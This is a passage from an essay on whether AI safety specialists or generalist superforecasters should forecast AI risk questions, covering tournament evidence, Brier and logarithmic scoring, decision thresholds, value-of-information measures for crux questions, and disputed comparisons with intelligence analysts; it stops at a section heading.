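# Who should forecast AI safety questions: the AI safety community, generalist superforecasters, or both

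## The two kinds of forecaster and what makes a forecast useful

Forecasting AI safety questions means assigning probabilities to events that bear on the dangers of advanced AI, such as a model becoming able to help build a biological weapon, a serious accident with a deployed system, or a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity. Governments, AI companies and the foundations that fund safety research can use these probabilities to decide what to prepare for and when. Two kinds of people are well placed to supply them. Generalist superforecasters have earned top records in forecasting tournaments, on questions that cover many subjects but are mostly short-term and often geopolitical. AI safety forecasters work on advanced AI and its risks, or have thought about them at length, and put numbers on what they expect. Anyone who commissions forecasts has to choose between the two groups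 or combine their forecasts.

Suppose a foundation is considering whether to pay for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. It wants to know how likely it is that, within two years, an AI model will match expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. The foundation has to ask someone for a judgement, because testing today's models will not settle the question. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluations cannot yet reliably predict the specific capabilities of future systems, and a dangerous capability may appear without the milder ones that should have given warning.

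The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most expected it after 2030. The institute reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that by April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists. A foundation that had planned around the typical forecast would have expected this capability about five years too late.

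The answer depended on the speed of AI progress, and the institute had chosen neither group for its record of predicting that. It had recruited the experts from molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and similar places, and the generalists for their results in geopolitical tournaments. The result is therefore a poor basis for judging experts or superforecasters in general.

### How superforecasters earn the name

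The study of forecasting skill in world affairs owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2005 he published an analysis of about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists, on subjects from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war. The specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out, as popular accounts tend not to, that they had little incentive to do their best, because the study had no formal competition and Tetlock had promised them anonymity.

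The tournament that followed in 2011 did have winners and losers. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, set five university-based teams to compete at predicting world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. (The often repeated claim that its forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts comes from the same tournament and is much less secure.)

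*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the superforecasters were selected. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, who gave probabilities on a website and could revise them until a question closed. At the end of the year the project put the 60 best, roughly the top 2%, in five elite teams of twelve. They did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if their success had been luck. On the project's error scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, the forecasts they made in a question's first week averaged 0.25, against 0.38 to 0.46 for the other groups. In the last week the figures were 0.07 against 0.16 to 0.26. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their high accuracy lasted two years in a row,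 across hundreds of questions.

The result is impressive, but it comes from selected people who worked in elite teams and were given the flattering label "superforecaster." Tetlock and colleagues say it is an open question how well these people would have done without the label. The tournament also did not measure how well a superforecaster does working alone, so it does not show what a client would get by hiring just one.

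The Good Judgment Project's questions included the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan, and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. The organisers aimed for questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, according to the blog post accompanying AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Superforecasters have therefore shown skill at forecasting events a few months away, with plenty of news to follow and real doubt about the outcome. Many AI safety questions are about technology that does not exist yet and cover years or decades, and some have answers far below 1%.

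How much of the skill carries over to a new domain is uncertain. Many of the traits and habits that correlated with accuracy in the project are general. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) lists intelligence, a willingness to look for contrary evidence, and how often people updated their forecasts, which was the strongest single behavioural predictor. But the correlates compiled by AI Impacts also include domain expertise and past performance "in the same broad domain", so good forecasters may be less accurate when the domain changes.

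### Experts, and which experts

Most published comparisons are between superforecasters and "experts". The latter usually means AI domain experts, who have professional knowledge of AI through research, industry or policy, and who may or may not belong to the AI safety community. For example, *Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, alongside 60 superforecasters. Only 20 of the industry members work at one of five leading AI companies. Some of the policy members come from organisations close to the safety community, such as GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and others from general think tanks such as Brookings. Readers therefore can't tell from these categories how AI safety forecasters as a group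 would have answered.

The virology study used the word even more loosely, for people who knew the threat but not necessarily the technology. A member of the institute gave a sensible reason for this in the discussion under the LEAP announcement, explaining that the institute tends to run its risk work as separate projects so that it can bring in people who know in detail how the harm would happen. A panel on AI-assisted bioweapons may well need virologists, but it also needs someone who can say how fast the models are improving.

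The three groups overlap. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, who wrote *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), work at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, or at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They are technical researchers who publish explicit forecasts about AI, so they count as both AI domain experts and AI safety forecasters. Members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, have published probabilities of AI catastrophe, which puts them on the border between generalists and AI safety forecasters. The three groups differ in how people enter them. Superforecasters qualify through accuracy, and domain experts through credentials such as a professorship, an employer or a citation count. AI safety forecasters mostly select themselves, because they care about the subject and are willing to give numerical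 forecasts.

Credentials are a doubtful guide to forecasting skill. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, acknowledges that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation. It argues that long-run progress in many technical fields has been surprisingly regular and that AI experts could exploit this regularity, but the survey had no outcomes yet to test whether they do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) names three further weaknesses of expert surveys: selection bias, sensitivity to the wording of questions, and anchoring, where respondents give answers too close to a number they have just seen.

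### Outside view and inside view

Forecasters can start from how often similar events have happened (the outside view) or from a model of how this particular case works (the inside view). The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to start with the outside view by considering several reference classes (sets of comparable past cases), and then turn to facts specific to the event.

Pimpale and colleagues made an outside-view forecast about AI. They used the release dates of past models to predict a general rating of ability (an Elo score, like those of chess players), then used that rating to predict success on particular tests. They checked such methods against 38 earlier models and projected that at the beginning of 2026, fairly basic AI agents would score 54% and the best ones 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems. The calculation uses no theory of how a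 model learns to program. They added an inside-view warning that the forecast might be too low, because developers had recently begun to get better results by letting models compute for longer before answering, and the method didn't account for this.

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI safety forecasters, has made a forecast that rests on a mechanism. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better still. No such loop has happened before, so there is no past frequency to use. The forecast therefore depends on the account of how the loop would work, and a single weak step in that account could make it wrong. But someone who only extends past trends could not see such a loop coming until it had already changed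 the trend.

Safety researchers use the outside view as well as the inside view, as the extrapolation above shows. A harder problem is that some important risks have no reference class, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster who insists on the outside view for these risks has to pick an analogy, and the forecast then depends heavily on that choice.

### Calibration and scoring rules

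Once the outcome of a question is known, anyone can score the forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone is a weak test. If 50 out of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless. A forecaster who gave 80% to 50 of the events, 40 of which happened, and 20% to the other 50, 10 of which happened, is just as well calibrated and far more informative.

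The Brier score captures the difference. For a question with two outcomes it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25, and the other averages 0.16. The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and reports 90% to sound decisive can expect 0.25 instead of 0.21.

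The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better, and the rule penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily.

| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
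| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If a forecaster gives 99% rather than 90% to an event that then doesn't happen, their Brier score rises by about a fifth and their logarithmic score doubles. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite. This is a reason to use the logarithmic rule where false certainty could be disastrous.

Published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same scale. The Good Judgment papers add the squared errors for both outcomes, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and need halving to match the table. The 2019 chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues prints this two-part formula for a 60% forecast but mistakenly gives 0.16 and 0.36, which count the squared error for only one outcome.

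### Accuracy, relevance and credibility

A low Brier score means that a panel was accurate on the questions it received, but it doesn't measure whether those questions mattered or whether anyone with power over the decision believed the answers.

The virology study shows that forecasts can be highly relevant even when their accuracy is in doubt. Its participants were badly wrong about when AI would reach the level in question, but they also estimated what would follow if it did. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper behind the study, reports that the median expert expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths to rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. In a related scenario, where AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza, the experts put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies secured their models against misuse and the law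 required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates bear directly on the foundation's choice, but they are very hard to check.

A forecast's credibility depends partly on who makes it. In a master class on superforecasting published by Edge (2015), the speaker said that decision-makers who think forecasting skill is impossible will not buy it. Machine learning researchers may be more willing to listen to other machine learning researchers, which is one argument for having some on the panel. Credibility also depends on wording. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He allegedly took this to mean better odds than that.

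Numerical forecasts can also mislead. The LEAP report originally stated that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that panellists had predicted the share of the panel that would later choose that scenario as the closest to reality, not the probability that it would come true. The institute corrected the wording.

### The case for each side

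One argument for specialists is that predicting what a larger model will be able to do requires understanding how ability grows with computing power and data. A newcomer may also not know which test results deserve attention. Specialists know which questions to ask, too, a skill that no scoring rule measures. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence by Technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb (2022), suggests shifting from generalists towards competent machine learning professionals who are keen on forecasting, though with only 40% confidence. Those professionals would still be chosen by performance.

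Generalists bring measured calibration and distance from the AI safety community's assumptions. People who already think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, and once they do, they read and talk to one another, so ten of them may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions. The generalists' distance shows in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than experts did. This gap, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, does not establish that the lower probabilities are right.

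Generalists came closer than specialists on at least one biological question. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% and the median virologist 40%. The virologists overestimated the novices most, even though they knew the laboratory work best. However, the samples were small and the difference between superforecasters and the experts was not statistically significant, so this result is weak grounds for a general rule.

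Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that now supplies professional superforecasters, replied to Arb's review that clients don't have to choose between the two kinds of forecaster and should use both wherever they can. Another commenter thought the main promise of forecasting platforms was that they could identify the real experts more reliably than doctorates do. On that view, a tournament helps choose among specialists, and the foundation should want AI researchers and AI safety forecasters to take part in one before it needs their advice.

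## Choosing questions whose answers would change a decision

The foundation has to choose its questions before it recruits forecasters. It should start from the decision it faces, because that determines how precise a forecast has to be and which disagreements between forecasters matter.

### The probability at which a decision changes

Suppose the DNA screening programme costs $2 million and would prevent an outbreak that does $100 million of damage. (The figures are invented.) If the probability of the outbreak is p, doing nothing costs $100 million × p on average, while the programme costs $2 million whatever happens. The programme is the cheaper option when p is above 2%. In general, a precaution that costs C and averts a loss L is worth taking when

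p > C/L

If one forecaster gives 0.5% and another gives 10%, the foundation should fund the programme only on the second forecast, so it has good reason to find out which forecaster is right. If the forecasts are 5% and 10%, it should fund the programme either way, even if the forecasters disagree deeply about AI. Their disagreement would affect the decision if the programme cost $7 million.

The rule assumes that the foundation can express costs and losses in the same unit, which means putting a price on deaths. It also assumes that a certain loss of $2 million is as bad as a 2% chance of losing $100 million. Many people would pay more than $2 million to avoid that risk, so they should act at a lower probability. The rule also assumes that the foundation must act now or not at all. If it can wait a year and learn more, it may do better by waiting. Finally, the rule assumes that the programme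 removes the whole risk. If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%.

Real precautions usually lower a risk without removing it. If a precaution lowers the probability from p₀ to p₁, it is worth taking when the reduction multiplied by the loss, (p₀ − p₁) × L, is greater than the precaution's cost, C. The safeguards in the virology study's influenza scenario cut the experts' estimate of the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. By those estimates, the safeguards are worth their yearly cost if an epidemic would do damage worth more than about 118 times that cost. The foundation couldn't have worked this out from the 1.25% alone. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) makes a similar complaint about human forecasting in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He argues that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome because they also need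 to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

### How much an answer would tell someone

Decision-makers can't wait for the answers to some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They need crux questions, which resolve sooner and whose answers would change a forecaster's view of the larger question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, rates crux questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast of the larger event.

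Call the larger event U and the crux c. The forecaster gives three probabilities: P(U), P(c), and P(U|c), which is the probability of U if c happens. The probability of U if c does not happen follows from these:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

The size of a change of mind from an old probability p to a new one q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in statistics:

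K(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster can expect from moving from p to q, if q is right. The value of information is the average improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × K(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × K(P(U|not c), P(U))

Someone whose initial probability for U is very close to 0% or 100% has little left to learn, so the raw figure is hard to compare between people. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide each person's figure by its maximum, the value of learning for certain whether U will happen, which is −P(U) ln P(U) − [1 − P(U)] ln[1 − P(U)].

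One superforecaster in the study gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The same forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or similar parts of life, and said that if this happened, they would raise their extinction forecast to 10%.

1. If the event does not happen, the extinction forecast falls to (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1)/0.995, or about 0.05%.
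2. The rise from 0.1% to 10% is worth 0.1 ln(100) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.367.
3. The fall from 0.1% to 0.05% is worth only 0.00015.
4. The average is 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00198.
5. The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question captures 25% of it.

By this measure, one very unlikely event accounts for a quarter of everything the forecaster could hope to learn about extinction.

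A question can score well here and still be useless for a decision. Suppose the foundation's threshold is 2%, and its forecaster starts at 5% and would move to 20% or 3% depending on the answer. The answer is informative, but the foundation should pay for the precaution at any of these probabilities. Decision theorists use "value of information" more narrowly, to mean the expected gain from being able to choose after learning the answer. That gain is zero for this forecaster. For the superforecaster above, suppose the precaution costs $2 million and the possible loss is $100 million. There is a 0.5% chance of a warning, after which spending $2 million would avert an expected loss of $10 million. The answer is therefore worth 0.5% of $8 million, or $40,000, if the warning comes early enough to act on.

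The institute's other measure, value of discrimination, is how far an answer should bring two disagreeing people together. The current disagreement between forecasters with probabilities a and b is what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

The same formula gives their disagreement after a yes and after a no. Averaging these results requires a single probability for the crux, which the institute gets from the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus this average. It can be negative, because some answers would increase the disagreement.

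In an invented example, a specialist gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux a 50% chance, while a generalist gives them 1% and 10%.

| | Specialist | Generalist | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 0.61 |
| If the crux event happens | 30% | 8% | 0.35 |
| If it does not | 10% | 0.22% | 0.38 |

Their odds on the crux are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean is 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The expected disagreement is 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.38 = 0.37, so the value of discrimination is 0.61 − 0.37 = 0.24, or 39% of the original disagreement.

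Either answer brings the two forecasters almost equally close on this measure. But suppose a foundation has a 2% threshold. If the event happens, both forecasters are above the threshold and agree that the foundation should pay, whereas they stay on opposite sides if it doesn't. So it makes sense to check a promising crux against the threshold as well as scoring it.

### Finding questions by interview

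McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether careful interviews would produce more informative questions than those forecasters already answer on public platforms. They interviewed 21 AI domain experts and 3 generalist superforecasters for about an hour each. The expert group leaned heavily towards the AI safety community. Thirteen of the 21 had professional or academic experience with AI risk, such as in technical safety or governance. The researchers found interviewees through their funder and their own contacts.

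Each interviewee began by estimating the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewer then asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 would raise that probability the most. The interviewee picked the best one and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They usually repeated this for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, following one path of increasingly serious warnings. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branching point is an event and each branch shows how much the final risk rises or falls. Interviewees could earn $1,000 if one of their ideas became one of the most valuable questions.

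The institute's staff turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these and other ratings to draw up a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. All eight had taken part in the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration with people worried about AI, so they knew the opposing arguments. Eleven concerned experts, whose average probability of extinction was 17%, rated random parts of the shortlist.

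To build a full tree, seven of the superforecasters also considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions. Their extinction forecast would rise almost elevenfold if all four warnings came true and fall to about a third of its original level if none did.

The table lists some of the questions with their value of information as a percentage of the maximum. "Alignment" means that an AI system pursues what its developers intend, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broad, roughly human abilities.

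| Event, and date by which the question resolves | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and a panel finds the response ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, movement or similar (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
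| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Heavy AI spending, hard alignment problems and little political attention to safety (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI exists that also passes tests of alignment (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (2040; from the platform Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters mostly found questions about concrete harm informative, while the experts learned more from questions about whether alignment had succeeded. The power-seeking question ranked in the top half for both groups, and its ranking among the superforecasters was the most robust when the researchers resampled the ratings. Among questions resolving by 2030, the one about AI shutting people out ranked highest for both groups, but its superforecaster average depends on the person in the worked example, whose value was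 25%. The other seven average about 0.5%. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant.

The interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the public platforms Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

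I would not put much weight on the figure of nine. Only the sceptical superforecasters rated the whole comparison set, and the experts ranked the Metaculus question on human-level machines third among the questions they saw. Most of the interview questions in the comparison had also been screened for informativeness, partly by the same eight people, while the researchers picked the platform questions mainly for their popularity. Users of those platforms were not looking for clues about extinction. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that searching deliberately for informative questions works better than picking popular ones, but it doesn't isolate what the interviews contributed.

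It provides even less evidence on whether specialists write better questions than generalists. Three superforecasters were interviewed, and all three raised concrete harms, which shows that generalists can do the exercise. But three people are far too few for a comparison, and the researchers chose them for their high engagement in an earlier tournament and their low estimates of AI risk. The institute's staff also wrote the final wording of everyone's questions, so the scores partly reflect the staff's skill. A fair test would interview equal numbers of specialists and generalists, keep the writers and raters from knowing who proposed each idea, and have both groups rate the results.

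Guessing what specialists care about is risky. In the study, five colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts' views well tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative. Among questions resolving by 2030, the ones they rated higher tended to be the ones the experts rated lower. The experts ranked second a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half.

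Asking the specialists directly is difficult because they were happy to talk for an hour but much less keen to rate questions, which takes practice and patience that superforecasters have more of. A sensible arrangement would have specialists supply the worries, trained writers phrase them as questions, and both specialists and superforecasters rate a short list. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, because producing 75 took so much work.

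### Turning a worry into a question

Specialists rarely state their worries in a form that can be scored. The institute's writers drafted several versions of each question and compared how much of the original worry each one captured. They looked for cases where the answer would be yes even though the feared event had not happened, or no even though it had. They also considered how hard the question would be to resolve and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it. Sometimes they moved a threshold to make the answer less certain in advance.

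The most obvious way a question can fail is by being vague. One interviewee named the arrival of advanced AI that plans and is "strategically aware", a description from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Two reasonable people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. The question therefore resolves as yes if Carlsmith himself says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. If he is unavailable, an expert panel decides instead. This settles who decides, but forecasters now have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the technology.

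A precise question can also fail to match the worry behind it. The question about AI shutting people out came from an interviewee who feared that many people would lose control over their own lives and that the response would be inadequate. The written version has several numerical thresholds, and meeting any one of them is enough. One is that AI systems keep 1% of a country's population from a substantial part of their money for a year. For scale, the writers note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. An overly strict fraud filter could conceivably meet the threshold without alarming the interviewee much.

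The pathogen question differs even more from the interviewee's original worry, which was that small groups would have the technology to make an extinction-level virus by 2030. The question resolves as yes if, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of biologists think such a pathogen is possible within the next 70 years and at least 30% think it could be made for under $5 million. That outcome is more likely and less frightening than the one the interviewee described.

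Other questions depend on information that a company may stop publishing. One interviewee thought it would be a warning sign if leading AI systems learned mainly through reinforcement learning (training by reward) with feedback only after long intervals. The question based on this concern can resolve yes in two ways. The first depends on how the public model with the best 2030 score on HELM, a set of language model tests, was trained. Nobody can settle this if the developer keeps its training methods secret or HELM no longer covers the leading models. The second depends on an expert panel's judgement of how five major systems were trained, but the panel would also need information about training methods. A careful question writer should name a substitute source in advance and say what happens if that one disappears too.

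Even a question that resolves cleanly can measure something other than what its readers think. The LEAP panel's 23% for "rapid" AI progress was a predicted share of panellists, but the original report presented it as a probability. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, analysed the mistake after another user spotted it. The analysis shows that a footnote mixed in a third question by describing the probability that panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description.

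The three questions have different answers even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of collectively choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Their probability that the panel chooses "rapid" should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The share of panellists who choose "rapid" is a quantity rather than a probability, and the best estimate of it depends on the scoring. In titotal's example, the same person should answer about 35% if the penalty is the squared error, which favours the average of the possible shares, and about 20% if it is the absolute error, which favours the median.

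Panellists probably did not work this out. The scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. It is therefore unclear what the 23% measures, even though the institute has now corrected the description.

The institute had a decent reason to word the question indirectly, because people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored, but objects that a single number cannot separate a panellist's view of AI from their view of the other panellists. The proposed remedy is to ask for the panellist's own probability without scoring it, and to add scorable questions about how the panel will vote. This seems right to me. A short trial in which a few respondents explained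 the question in their own words would probably have exposed the problem. The error affected one question out of 18, and the institute maintains that its main findings stand.

### Whether anyone acts on the forecasts

Most of the evidence that AI forecasts influence decisions comes from the forecasters. Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute and a co-author of *Conditional Trees*, discloses his interest in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He says there that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable, and that the institute has advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at American and British government agencies. He adds that confidentiality prevents him from giving many details. Outsiders can't check what these organisations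 would have done without the forecasts.

One of Rosenberg's examples is partly on the public record. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters expected AI to reach the ceiling of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its announcement. Rosenberg says he was told that the forecasts played a part in the decision. The search for crux questions should lead to decisions like this one, in which a funder learned that the available measures were uninformative and paid for new ones. But Open Philanthropy also funded *Conditional Trees*, so it already favoured forecasting, and a sceptical government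 department might have ignored the same result.

A former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold wrote the post that Rosenberg was answering, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The forecaster estimates that effective altruist donors have put close to $100 million into forecasting, and finds hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. Malaria charities, by comparison, can point to lives saved. The forecaster suspects that forecasting survives partly because it is an enjoyable game that feels productive. One commenter added that Rosenberg's defence was nearly empty without its AI examples, so the institute's work should compete for money with other AI safety projects. Rosenberg broadly agreed with comparing it to those projects.

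Some people friendlier to forecasting have similar doubts. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* found the publicly visible impact of the funded platforms Metaculus and INFER underwhelming for the money, though private influence might make up for it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an organiser of the yearly AI Digest survey called its impact unclear, but ran the 2026 edition anyway because it seemed at least somewhat useful and had taken only 18 hours to set up. A survey that takes so little time can be worthwhile even if it changes few decisions, but a project with dozens of interviews needs a stronger justification.

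Eva Vivalt, who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, wrote in a comment on the original post that she knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts improve decisions, though she was working on one. She believes that organisations with very large budgets are interested in forecasts but that most will do nothing substantive with them. A foundation can check whether it is among that majority by writing down, before it sees the panel's forecasts, what it plans to do and what probability would change its mind, and later comparing that note with what it did.

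## What comparisons outside AI show about generalists and experts

People often ask generalists for forecasts because they believe generalists predict better than experts, even on the experts' own subjects. Most of the evidence for this comes from world politics, disease outbreaks and social science. The experts in those studies were intelligence analysts, epidemiologists and economists, not AI safety forecasters, so the results can only suggest which kinds of AI questions suit generalists and which suit experts.

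### The claim about intelligence analysts

On 1 November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. News reports and Wikipedia repeated the figure.

People usually cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues for this claim. It covers 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events. But Ignatius can't have got his number from this paper. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence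 community* that fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. Although they work for Good Judgment, they don't know what his source was either.

Goldstein's main comparison also varies both who made the forecasts and how the organisers combined them. The project's volunteers stated probabilities. An algorithm called All Surveys Logit took the most recent ones, gave more weight to people with better records, relevant expertise and promising psychological test results, and pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1. The analysts' forecast was the price in a market that apparently had few trades. The researchers picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

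Comparing one market with another is fairer. The project also ran a market for its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market, according to the Arb review by technicalities and colleagues. They later put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The algorithm might have improved the analysts' forecasts too, but no one has published a test of that.

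It is unclear how much the market held the analysts back. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that markets and polls of forecasters were statistically tied when the market had an automated trader that always offered a price. Both markets in Goldstein's paper had such a trader, so Arb's explanation may be incomplete. In the 2024 study, the choice of forecasters made a larger difference than the choice between a market and a poll, and small crowds of elite forecasters beat ordinary crowds three times their size. The paper still cites Goldstein as showing that elite forecasters beat analysts who had classified information.

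Goldstein didn't test elite forecasters separately, as Tim Oliver pointed out in the discussion under the Arb review. All Surveys Logit pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Misha Yagudin, who co-wrote the review, at first defended its wording by quoting a 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues that calls the result a victory for superforecasters. Good Judgment then confirmed that there had been no superforecaster-only pool, and Yagudin acknowledged that the citations were misleading. Oliver also questioned how much of the gap between the forecasters and the analysts was due to pooling. Other possible explanations are that the volunteers received gift cards and that analysts may trust secret information too much. Goldstein's data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

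Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler argue indirectly that a superforecaster market might well have beaten the analysts' market. The All Surveys Logit algorithm clearly beat the analysts' market in the tournament's third year, and in the fourth year its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a superforecaster market on the same questions. The argument is reasonable, but it combines results from different years, and a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

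Christian Ruhl, another commenter, doubted that the analysts' market measured expertise. Analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the rouble. The market also differs from the reports that analysts write for policymakers. An earlier study found the market more accurate than those reports, based on probabilities that five other analysts read into them. Mandel (2019) disputes this finding in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. The readers' accuracy in their own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the probabilities they attributed to the reports, so the reports' scores may reflect the readers' forecasting skill more than the report writers' skill.

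### What is left of the belief

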